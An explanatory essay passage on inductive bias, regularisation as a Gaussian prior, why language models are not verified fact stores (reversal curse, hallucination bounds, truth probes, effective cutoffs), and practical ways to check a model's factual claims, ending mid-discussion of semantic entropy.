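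Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject Wolpert's claim that all algorithms are equivalent, because he has not justified the equal weights in his averaging. They defend a weaker claim that does not depend on averaging, which is that every algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another does well. They add that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a set of candidate models. Such a method can have a proven guarantee relative to the candidates, even though the candidates may not suit the problem.

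One example of such a guarantee is a bound that Goldblum and colleagues use. If a developer compares *M* finished models on *n* held-out examples, then with 99% probability, no model's true error exceeds its held-out error by more than √((ln *M* + ln 100) / (2*n*)). This margin is 2.4 percentage points for 100 million models and 20,000 examples (Goldblum and colleagues state a looser 3.4), and 13 points for ten models and 200 examples. The bound assumes that future cases come from the same source as the held-out ones, which the data can't prove.

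### Listing a model's assumptions

The practical task is therefore to find the assumptions a model depends on and test them where possible. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) traces a neural network's bias to its architecture, starting weights, optimiser, training and stopping procedures, regularisation and loss. The choice of data should be added at the top of this list because it comes before all the others.

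| Choice | Assumption | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements and labels | The records contain what matters, and the labels are right | Have experts relabel a random sample, and look for identical records with different answers |
| Excluded data | The missing cases follow the same pattern | Label a random sample of them and score the model on it |
| Architecture | The answer has a form that this design can express easily | Make changes to the input that should not matter, and compare with a more flexible model |
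| Loss | Errors matter in proportion to what the loss charges for them | Compare held-out errors with their real costs |
| Regularisation | Some settings, usually those with small weights, are more likely | Retrain with a penalty ten times weaker and ten times stronger |
| Optimiser | Among settings that fit, the one it reaches is a good choice | Retrain with a different optimiser and different starting weights |
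| Stopping rule | Further training would mostly fit noise | Score earlier and later versions on fresh examples |

Someone who has only the saved model can run the tests on inputs and labels, but the retraining tests need the developer's data and code. Retraining shows where an assumption affects the answers. Finding out which answers are right requires new labels. If two versions disagree about claim 100, for example, the insurer should investigate some claims of that kind.

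**Measurements, labels and exclusions.** Suppose an insurer's investigators examine 200 of its 1,000 claims and find 60 frauds. The database records the other 800 as honest only because nobody examined them. The insurer then investigates a random 100 of those 800 and finds five frauds, which suggests about 40 in the whole group. The original labels would therefore have missed about 40 of 100 frauds. A held-out test with the same labels could not reveal this, because it would count the detection of any of those 40 as an error. Leaving out the 800 claims would avoid the false labels, but the model would then learn only from claims that had already looked suspicious.

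**Architecture.** A convolutional network, a common design for images, applies the same small pattern detector at every position. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes this as a fully connected network with some parameters removed and others forced to be equal. The design builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A user can test the second assumption by shifting an object in the image and checking whether the output changes. The test is worth running even when the design seems to guarantee the result. Wilson cites a 2023 finding that trained vision transformers, which don't have this constraint, can respond more consistently to shifts than convolutional networks, which introduce small errors when they sample the image.

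**Loss.** Suppose five similar repairs cost £100, £100, £100, £100 and £1,600, and a model has to predict one figure for all of them. Squared error is lowest at the mean, £400, while absolute error is lowest at the median, £100. An insurer setting aside money for all the repairs needs the mean, but the median is more useful to a customer who wants to know what a typical repair costs.

**Optimiser.** Suppose two warning signs always appear together in the training data and the correct score for the pair is 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly. Gradient descent, the method that trained the coin model, starts at (0, 0), changes both weights equally and reaches (1, 1). A method that adjusts one weight at a time reaches (2, 0). A new claim with only the first sign then scores 1 under one model and 2 under the other. How much the optimiser matters in large networks is less clear. Wilson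 and Goldblum and colleagues both argue that the architecture matters more, partly because a study that drew weights at random until some fitted the data found that their average accuracy could compete with that of normal training. But two models with the same average accuracy can still disagree about a particular claim.

**Stopping rule.** BYU's lecture slides *Inductive Bias* describe a common rule in which the developer checks the model on a validation set after each pass through the data. If the score has not improved for a chosen number of passes, the developer stops training and keeps the best version so far. This assumes that a model that has gone that long without improving has nothing left to learn. The larger models in Song and Ye's experiments memorised their examples well before they learned the general rule, so a short waiting period could have ended training before they learned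 it.

### How a penalty on weights becomes a prior

Regularisation often adds a penalty to the loss during training, usually the sum of the squared weights multiplied by a strength, λ. For a simple model, we can work out exactly which belief about the weights this penalty represents, though developers may think of it as a technical fix for overfitting.

Suppose a model predicts an amount *f<sub>i</sub>* for example *i*, and the actual amount *y<sub>i</sub>* differs from it by Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise with standard deviation σ. The probability density of the observed amount is then proportional to exp(−(*y<sub>i</sub>* − *f<sub>i</sub>*)² / 2σ²). Suppose also that, before seeing any data, the developer expects each weight *w<sub>j</sub>* to come from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero with standard deviation τ. This assumption, called the prior, gives each weight a probability density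 proportional to exp(−*w<sub>j</sub>*² / 2τ²).

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a set of weights given the data is proportional to the product of all these terms. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

Σ(*y<sub>i</sub>* − *f<sub>i</sub>*)² / 2σ² + Σ*w<sub>j</sub>*² / 2τ² + a constant

Multiplying everything by 2σ² doesn't change which weights give the smallest value:

Σ(*y<sub>i</sub>* − *f<sub>i</sub>*)² + (σ²/τ²) Σ*w<sub>j</sub>*² + a constant

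This is squared error plus a squared penalty with λ = σ²/τ². The weights that minimise the penalised loss are therefore the most probable weights given the data and the Gaussian prior. A large λ means the developer expects small weights (a small τ) or noisy data (a large σ). The equivalence holds only for the most probable setting of the weights, whereas a full Bayesian calculation would average the predictions of all settings.

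Suppose a model has one weight *w* and predicts *w* every time, and four observations add up to 12. Without a penalty, the best weight is their mean, 3. With the penalty, it is 12 / (4 + λ). If σ = 2 and τ = 1, then λ = 4 and the weight falls to 1.5. The prior gives a weight beyond ±3 a probability of only 0.3%, so four noisy observations are not enough to bring the weight close to 3. With 400 observations and the same mean, the weight would be 1,200 / 404, or 2.97.

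The assumption also depends on units. If one developer records a claim in pounds and another in thousands of pounds, the first needs a weight a thousand times smaller to make the same prediction. The same λ then barely shrinks the first developer's weight but may shrink the second's severely. Developers therefore often rescale their features before training, and in doing so they choose which weights count as small.

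A different penalty gives a different prior. Wilson fitted curves using powers of *x* up to the 15th, with a penalty that grew with the power. This corresponds to a prior under which high powers are likely to contribute little but aren't ruled out. Across three problems and a range of dataset sizes, the penalised curve matched or outperformed both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-power curve. A developer who expects a mostly smooth pattern can therefore keep a flexible model without deciding in advance how complicated the answer may be.

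### Why simplicity depends on the language

Wilson's penalty and minimum description length both favor simple rules, but the length of a rule depends on the language used to write it. Among the insurer's eight rules, "the policy is new" looks simplest because it uses only one of the three recorded facts. Now suppose another insurer uses the same codes but swaps two of them, writing 011 for claim 100 and 100 for claim 011.

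The five labelled claims look the same in both systems, but in the second system the first digit is 1 exactly when a claim has at least two of the original warning signs. The original rule, "the policy is new", becomes "at least two digits are 1". Each insurer's one-digit rule is the other's two-out-of-three rule. A learner that prefers one-digit rules would therefore choose differently in the two systems and give opposite answers for claims 100 and 011, even though its training table would be identical.

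We may be right to reject the second coding as contrived, but we would be relying on our knowledge of insurance, not on the five answers. With less familiar data, such as measurements from a new sensor, it may be much harder to tell which coding is natural.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a very general preference for simplicity. It considers every possible program and halves a program's prior probability for each extra bit of length. The length of the shortest program that produces some data is their Kolmogorov complexity, which again depends on the programming language. The invariance result limits how much. Suppose the shortest program for a rule takes 200 bits in language V, and an interpreter for V takes 1,000 bits to write in language U. Putting the interpreter in front of the program gives a U program of 1,200 bits. In general, for any data *x*,

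*K*<sub>U</sub>(*x*) ≤ *K*<sub>V</sub>(*x*) + *c*

where *c* is the length of the interpreter and does not depend on *x*. The same argument works in the other direction with a different constant. Predictors based on the two languages therefore have total code lengths that differ by no more than a fixed number of bits, however long the data run. Over a billion tokens, a difference of 1,000 bits is negligible.

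This answer is strong for very long sequences but weak for the insurer, whose five yes/no answers contain at most five bits. Any realistic interpreter takes far more, so two languages can rank the eight rules in opposite orders without violating the result. Even with a lot of data, the bound limits only the total disagreement, which could fall on the one case a user cares about.

Solomonoff's method also can't run on a computer, because no program can find the shortest program for every set of data. Researchers have to use substitutes. Goldblum and colleagues generated the number sequences they gave GPT-3 from formulas built with addition, multiplication and integer division, so "simple" meant having a short formula in that small language. For an ordinary classifier, a developer can test whether the coding matters by recoding the inputs in another reasonable way, such as replacing a birth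 date with an age or two amounts with their ratio, then retraining. If the answers for new cases change, the developer needs either more labels for those cases or a reason from outside the data to prefer one coding.

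## Why a trained model is not a store of verified facts

Changing how the inputs are encoded can change which pattern a learner finds, but some facts follow no pattern in any encoding. A language model that has learned to add can work out a sum that nobody has written down before. But no rule leads from a person's name to their birthday, so the model must either retain the date from its training text or guess it. A reader can't tell from the answer whether the date was retained or guessed.

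### A database record and a fact held in parameters

Suppose a town's register office keeps a database of births. The row for Anna Berg, an invented resident, gives her birthday as 4 March, along with the hospital certificate number and the date a clerk made the entry. A language model whose training text mentions Anna Berg may also answer "4 March", but it holds the date very differently.

| | Row in the register | Fact held in parameters |
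|---|---|---|
| Source | The row gives the certificate number | Nothing links the date to a document, and a request for a source produces probable text that may be false |
| Date of entry | The row gives the day | At best, the developer publishes one cutoff for all the training text |
| Correction | The clerk changes one field | The developer adjusts parameters that also affect other answers, then has to look for side effects |
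| Deletion | The clerk removes the row | There is no row to remove, and a filter on the output leaves the parameters unchanged |
| Nothing known | The search returns no rows | The model still gives a probability to every possible next token, so it can produce a date |

The register can contain mistakes too, since a clerk may copy a date wrongly. But the row identifies the certificate it was copied from, so anyone who doubts it can compare the two. Razniewski, Yates and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* that language models are not a suitable substitute for an explicit knowledge base (a database of facts about named things), though they could help people extend and maintain one.

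### What training rewards

Suppose 100 training documents give Anna Berg's birthday, 70 of them as 4 March and 30 as 14 March. If the model gives 4 March probability *p* and 14 March probability 1 − *p*, its total loss on these dates is −70 ln *p* − 30 ln(1 − *p*). This loss is lowest when *p* matches the observed share, 0.7. Because the formula doesn't include which date is correct, the loss is the same whether the 70 documents were written by people who checked her birth certificate or consist of one mistaken obituary and 69 websites that copied it. A model therefore learns a repeated error as readily as a repeated fact.

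The two dates end up in a single set of probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the model answers 14 March 30% of the time, and at 0.5 it does so about 16% of the time. Lowering the temperature makes the model give the more common date more often, but doesn't make that date more likely to be true. Someone reading the documents could see which ones cite the certificate and trust those. The model may learn to link a date with a kind of source if the text does, but its answer to a plain question about the birthday still draws on both dates.

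Post-training changes these probabilities in favour of answers that people or automatic checkers scored highly. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), it reduces some errors that models pick up from their training text, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It can also make "I don't know" a more probable reply. However, only answers to the prompts in the post-training data are scored, and nobody checks the rest of what the model might state. The paper also cites a 2024 finding that fine-tuning on new information may lower the rate of false statements at first but raise it later.

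### Language models as knowledge bases

The idea that a language model might replace a database predates ChatGPT. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) tested several models, including BERT, which learns by filling in missing words. They turned facts into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ____". They counted a model as knowing a fact if it filled the gap correctly. To fill each gap, the model ranked about 21,000 possible tokens.

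On questions with one-token answers, the largest version of BERT ranked the right answer among its top ten 57.1% of the time, compared with 63.5% for a system trained for the task. This was striking for a model with 340 million parameters and no training in answering questions. But counting any right answer in the top ten is a generous standard, since a register that returned ten dates per person would be of little use. BERT also did very badly on relations where items on each side can have several matches, such as countries and their neighbours.

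*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) lists further weaknesses that later studies found. Models got some answers right by guessing from names, such as predicting a birthplace in Italy for someone with an Italian-sounding name. They also gave inconsistent answers when researchers reworded or negated the sentence. Petroni and colleagues had already noticed that wording mattered and argued that their scores were therefore a lower bound. That is a fair argument about what a model can produce with the best wording, but a user doesn't know in advance which wording is best.

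### The reversal curse

A language model may give a fact in one direction and not the other, whereas a clerk can search a register by name or by date because both are in the same row. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", using 900 short documents with the name first and 900 with the description first. For facts trained with the description first, the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when the question started from the description, but gave the right description 0.1% of the time when the question started from the name.

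In a second group of facts, the name came first in training. The model got 50.0% right when tested in the same order and none when tested in reverse. In the reverse test, it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the set, so there was no sign of a weak memory that better sampling might bring out.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It succeeded 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 child-parent pairs. When asked to name the child of each parent, it succeeded for only 33% of the pairs, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This is weaker evidence than the test with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text. Post-training might also have made the model reluctant to discuss private individuals, but Llama-1 models without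 such post-training showed a similar gap.

The reversal curse concerns facts held in a model's parameters. When Berglund and colleagues put "A is B" in the prompt, models could infer "B is A". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a valid reversal also needs the right inverse relation. For example, "Mary is Tom's mother" implies that Tom is Mary's child, not that Tom is Mary's mother.

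Researchers have since found several ways to reduce the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the order reversed but names kept intact. They explain that more data alone doesn't help because most facts are rare, so even trillions of tokens may contain a given fact in only one order. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) claims to overcome it in ordinary next-token models by adding regularising examples to the training data.

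These results show that the reversal curse is not a permanent limit on language models, but they don't show that a repaired model holds a fact as a register does. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two such training methods on four benchmarks. Both succeeded only when training also included predicting the item that answers the reversed question. The internal representations looked more like two separate entries, one for each direction, than a single fact. If the entries are separate, correcting one might leave the old answer in the other.

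### Why facts seen once lead to errors

Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Plausible but false statements like these are called hallucinations.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argued that some models would produce false statements even if their training text contained no mistakes. Their argument uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a collection of text contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of these concern a person who appears in no other statement. If someone removes one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the person it concerns appears in none of the other 9,999. A new statement from the same source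 is much like the removed one, so there is about a 20% chance that it concerns someone missing from the collection.

A model that imitates this source well will also write about missing people roughly 20% of the time. It has no basis for choosing their dates, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, so almost all of these statements will be false. Kalai and Vempala turned this reasoning into an inequality that holds for at least 99% of training sets:

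hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible false ones) − 7/√*n*

Here *n* is the number of training documents. Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities for whole statements differ from their frequency in the source. If a calibrated model gives each statement in a group a probability of one in a million, those statements each make up, on average, a millionth of the source text. This differs from the everyday test of whether answers given with a stated confidence of 90% are right 90% of the time.

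The inequality applies when the training documents are independent draws from one unchanging source, each document contains at most one fact, all the facts are true, and the model writes without a prompt. Most importantly, the facts must be arbitrary, meaning that once someone has seen the training text, every unseen statement is on average equally likely to be true. Sums don't meet this condition, because a learner can work out which unseen sums are right. The titles of articles may be arbitrary, but they usually appear many times, so the inequality doesn't explain why models invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause.

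For a sentence about who ate what, where and when, there are so many false alternatives that the third term is close to zero, and with a million documents the last term is only 0.7 percentage points. But a birthday has only 364 false dates for each true one, so the third term is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, and the inequality gives no useful bound when 20% of facts are seen once. The 2025 paper solves this problem.

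### From writing statements to classifying them

Kalai and colleagues related the task of writing true statements to the simpler task of recognising them. They divided all plausible statements into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. They then imagined a test in which half the items come from the source text, which is all valid, and half are random errors. Any language model can take this test. It labels a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise labels it an error. The result is

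error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

where δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their actual share of the source text.

The proof covers the classifier's two kinds of mistake, rejecting valid statements and accepting errors. Twice the contribution of rejected valid statements to the classification error equals their share of the source text. The model gives everything below the threshold a total probability within δ of that share. At most |*V*|/|*E*| of this total can fall on valid statements, since each gets no more than 1/|*E*|, and the rest falls on errors. Twice the contribution of accepted errors is their number divided by |*E*|. The model gives each of them more than 1/|*E*|, so their total probability is at least that large. Adding these amounts and rearranging gives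 the inequality.

Suppose the source text mentions 1,000 people equally often. A model has learned the birthdays of 800, and for each of the other 200 it spreads the probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors, so the threshold is 1/364,000. Each learned date has a probability of 1/1,000 and passes. Each date for an unknown person has a probability of 1/365,000 and fails. The classifier therefore rejects 200 of the 1,000 valid statements and accepts no errors, so its error rate on the half-and-half test is 10%. Both totals in δ are 0.8, so δ is zero. By the inequality, the model's error rate is at least 20% minus 1/364, or 19.7%. Its actual error rate is 200/1,000 × 364/365, or 19.9%.

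Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the statements above the threshold make up 80% of the source text but the model gives them a total probability of only 70%, scaling up their probabilities and scaling down the rest would reduce the loss. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment will generally have made it by the end of training.

The same method covers questions. Suppose each question has one correct answer, chosen at random, and "I don't know" is also valid. Kalai and colleagues then show that, with at least 99% probability,

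error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − 2/(wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *N* is the number of training examples and the share seen once is the number of questions answered exactly once in training, divided by *N*. For birthdays, the second term is only 2/364, or 0.5 points. With a 20% share, a million examples and δ at zero, the error rate must be at least 7.7%. With 100 million examples it must be at least 18%. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated method exists whose error rate barely exceeds the share of facts seen once, so the lower bound can't rise much further.

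This error rate is an average weighted by how often each question occurs in the training source. The rate will be far lower for users who ask mainly about Einstein and far higher for those who ask about people mentioned only in a single obituary. The bound also assumes perfect training data. Mistakes in the text, or a model that is badly suited to the task, can add to the error. Kalai and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, which answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a related reasoning model, spells the word out and counts correctly.

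### Testing the theory and relaxing its assumptions

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested how the share of facts seen only once in training affects hallucination. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each training statement listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. A bigram model can easily combine true statements into a false one, because it chooses the year from all the years that followed the same genre in its data, regardless of the film. As the share of facts seen once went from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to 50%. The rate stayed well below the share because miscalibration, which the inequality subtracts from the share, rose too.

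Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four transformer models, two from the T5 family and two from GPT-2, on invented biographies. The share seen once ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and lower shares again led to fewer hallucinations. To test whether deliberate miscalibration could help, they took the small T5 model, with a 27.65% share, and repeated 5% of the training examples ten times in the last stage of training. Hallucination fell by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same, though it would have kept improving slowly without the repeats.

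In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while repetition at the start reduced it by 8 to 10%. These results broadly support the theory but don't give developers a reliable way to reduce hallucination. Repetition makes a model more confident about the repeated examples, so it may write about them more often and about everything else less. The experiments used older models and neatly structured facts, so we can't use them to estimate the hallucination rate of a current chatbot.

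Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements that are not in its training data. Suppose at most *K* statements are true and |*U*| statements are unseen. If every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, then with probability at least 1 − *d*,

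hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − *K* / (*d* × |*U*|))

In the 1,000-birthday example, *K* is 1,000 and |*U*| is 364,200. If *d* is 10%, at least 97% of the model's unseen output must be false. The inequality does not include calibration or the number of documents, so more training data can't remove hallucination as long as the model keeps producing unseen statements.

The argument depends mainly on the condition that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which fails wherever a model has learned a useful rule. For example, a model that has learned to add can produce a correct new sum, which is an innovation but not a hallucination in any ordinary sense. The framework also counts any statement the source could have produced as a fact, so it has no separate notion of truth. Das and Srivastava tested the idea on customer reviews by asking people and language models whether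 a generated text could be a review. Innovation and hallucination rose together, but the test measured whether the text looked like a review, not whether it was true.

The result is also much weaker when expressed using missing facts instead of innovation, because this requires dividing by *K* + 1. With 20% of the source missing and 1,000 true statements, the guaranteed hallucination rate is at most 0.02%.

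### Which systems can escape

The 2025 inequality applies to a base model of any architecture, as long as its training data are valid. It implies errors only when δ is small, as it usually is after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that all language models must hallucinate. They describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it can't hold a general conversation.

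Abstaining works by making δ large. Suppose the model in the birthday example replies "I don't know" for all 200 unknown people, although the source text always gives a date. These replies are above the threshold, so statements above the threshold have a total probability of 1 in the model but only 0.8 in the source. δ is therefore 0.2, which cancels the 20% from the classification errors, and the inequality no longer implies any mistakes.

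The pretraining loss discourages a model from answering "I don't know". When a training text states a birthday the model doesn't know, a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a loss of 8.5 bits on the date. If it instead gives 99% of the probability to "I don't know" and spreads the rest evenly over the dates, its loss is 15.2 bits. Post-training can make abstaining worthwhile, but it can also worsen calibration. OpenAI found that GPT-4's probabilities on a multiple-choice exam closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. Many tests still give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who tune for high scores have a reason to favour guessing.

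### Signals of truth inside the model

A system that abstains selectively needs to tell the 800 familiar people from the other 200. There is good evidence that the model's internal numbers can help. Researchers look for such information with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's representations of text. If a probe can separate true statements from false ones using a weighted sum of those numbers, the weights define a "truth direction".

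*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple statements also worked well on logical variations and on short question-answering tasks. This is evidence that a model has information about a fact beyond what it outputs. But *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes the probes as more fragile than researchers had assumed. It recounts that earlier probes trained only on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, and that probes trained on a single task failed on others, though training on more than 40 datasets improved the results.

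A probe that rejects a false answer may also be detecting the model's uncertainty, which is useful but doesn't show that the parameters hold the right answer. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) introduced a stricter test. For each question, it paired every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and counted the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. It compared scores from a probe with scores based on the model's token probabilities. If the probe ranks the answers better, the model has what the paper calls hidden knowledge.

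One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B, a model from Google, gave these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | near 0 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | near 0 | 0.002 |
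| Volvo Buses | yes | near 0 | 0.465 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model's probability of writing each answer is higher for the correct one in three pairs, whereas the probe scores the correct one higher in all eight. The model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, so the researchers had to add it from their dataset.

Gekhman and colleagues ran this comparison on about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probe beat the best score based on token probabilities by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 samples. Some apparent gaps in a model's knowledge are therefore failures to produce information that its parameters contain.

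The same seems to be true of larger models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models encoded nearly all the facts in its benchmark but often failed to recall them. When the models reasoned before answering, they recalled a substantial share of the facts they had missed. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning lets models recall facts that they miss even in repeated attempts at a direct answer. The size of the gain depends on whether the model would otherwise answer without reasoning. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised recall by just over one percentage point in GPT-OSS-20B, which already reasons by default.

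These findings are compatible with the statistical theory, which concerns facts that can't be determined from the training text. Better recall can retrieve Anna Berg's birthday if the parameters hold some information about it, but not if the date was never in the text.

### Why an internal signal is not verification

Verifying a statement means checking it against evidence that doesn't depend on whoever made it. A probe can't provide that evidence, because it reads a model's internal activations, which are shaped by the same parameters and training text as the model's answer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* acknowledges that its probes are likely to capture an overlap between objective truth and what people widely believe. It also leaves open whether models use this signal when they produce an answer.

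People who build a probe have to verify some answers themselves. Gekhman and colleagues trained theirs on answers they had marked right or wrong using a dataset of known facts. The study covered four subjects (spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors), and accuracy on these doesn't guarantee accuracy on drug doses or court rulings. To find out, a user would need to test the probe on a new set of checked answers about the new subject.

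Ranking answers correctly is also easier than deciding whether to accept one. In the Volvo example, the best answer has a probe score of only 0.465, so a rule that accepts scores above 0.5 would reject all six answers. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among 1,000 sampled answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached only 32.0% even when they added the correct answer to the candidates by hand.

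A probe score also doesn't show when a claim was true. If a minister resigns after the training cutoff, the score for "she is the minister" stays the same. If 69 websites copied an obituary of Anna Berg that wrongly gave the date as 4 March, a high score for that date may just reflect the copying. Finding the error would still require checking the register office's records.

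## Checking what a model states as fact

The register office is enough to check the answer about Anna Berg's birthday because that answer contains only one claim. Most chatbot answers contain several, and each may need a different source. Suppose a chatbot without a search tool writes this about an invented museum: "The Harwick Museum opened in 1931 and holds 12,000 objects. Entry costs £9. Its founder, a local doctor, disliked the building." A person can check this answer by splitting it into single claims, asking whether the training text could have contained each one, comparing each with an independent source, and recording the result.

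### Checking one claim at a time

Each claim in an answer can be true or false regardless of the rest. The museum answer contains five claims: the opening year, the number of objects, the price, the founder's profession and the founder's opinion. Words such as "because" add a claim that is easy to miss. "The museum closed because fewer people visited" contains three claims: the museum closed, fewer people visited, and the drop in visitors caused the closure.

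An answer that amounts to "I don't know" may need checking too. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that don't exist, examined 64 replies in which a model had declined to answer. Twenty-three still made specific claims about related concepts, and 11 of those 23 replies contained false information.

Asking whether the training text could have contained a claim shows what kind of error to expect, but not whether the claim is true. The opening year won't change and may appear in many documents. The price and the number of objects change, so the model could reproduce its training text correctly and still be wrong today. The founder's opinion can be in the training text only if somebody wrote it down, and the outcome of an event after the training cutoff can't be there.

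An independent source is one that didn't get its information from the model or from the pages the model was trained on. The best choice is usually the original record, such as a birth register, a statute or a price list. Two websites that copied the same encyclopedia article count as one source, and a page written with a chatbot may repeat the model's error. A second model isn't independent if it was trained on the same text.

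For the museum, the record might look like this:

| Claim | Could the training text contain it? | Independent source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum opened in 1931 | Yes, and the date can't change | Council minutes from 1931 | Confirmed |
| It holds 12,000 objects | Yes, but the number changes | Latest annual report: 14,500 | Out of date |
| Entry costs £9 | Yes, but the price changes | Today's price list: £11 | Out of date |
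| The founder was a local doctor | Yes | Company records: a local pharmacist | False |
| The founder disliked the building | Only if someone wrote it down | None found | Unverified |

An unverified claim needs its own category, because counting it as true or false could misstate the model's accuracy. The record should also include the prompt, the date of each source and the model's version, because a later version may answer differently.

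A long document may contain too many claims to check. If it contains 1,000, a checker could look up a random 100. Finding eight errors would suggest an error rate of about 8%, with a 95% range of roughly 4% to 15%. Even if the checker found no errors, the rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. The sample doesn't show which of the other 900 claims are wrong, so any claim that an important decision depends on still needs its own check.

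### Why a stated cutoff can mislead

A model may not be up to date as of its published training cutoff. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) tested this by measuring how well different models predicted monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023. The month whose versions a model predicted best was that model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

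RedPajamas, a family of open models, was trained on a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but its effective cutoff was around mid-2019 because over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in its training data were versions from before 2023. Most of these older versions came from crawls, which are bulk downloads of web pages. A crawl from 2023 includes many pages that nobody has updated for years, some with Wikipedia text dating back to 2016. Developers run software to remove duplicates, but it often misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers.

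The developers of another model, FalconRW, left Wikipedia's own site out of its training data. The model still predicted Wikipedia text from around January 2020 best, because other websites had copied it. By contrast, models trained on the Pile, a public dataset, closely matched its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, which the dataset includes three times. Training on the Pile without the duplicates moved the effective cutoff earlier.

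Cheng and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a model with a reported 2023 cutoff for tax advice and gets the 2022 rules. The models they tested are now old, so a current model may not have a gap of nearly four years like that of RedPajamas. But the reported cutoff is only the latest possible date for the training text, and the model may still give an older version of a fact that changed before then.

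### Checks that use only the model

Looking up every claim takes time, and three cheaper checks can help decide which to look up first.

**Rewording the question** detects answers that depend on how the user asks. "When did the Harwick Museum open?" and "Was the Harwick Museum open in 1935?" should get compatible answers. Rewording can also remove an assumption. If a user asks why the founder disliked the building, the model may supply a reason even if the founder didn't dislike it, so it's better to ask what the founder thought of the building. Reversing a question is a less reliable test, because the reversal curse can make a model miss a true fact.

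**Repeated sampling** detects answers that depend on chance. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, 2024) call a false answer a confabulation if it is also arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed might change it. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib might answer correctly on one attempt and give a similar but incorrect target on the next.

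Their method samples ten answers to the same question at a temperature of 1. A language model then compares the answers and groups two together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "4 March" and "She was born on March 4th" belong to one group. The method estimates the probability *p* of each meaning, most simply as its share of the ten answers, and computes the semantic entropy, −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*.

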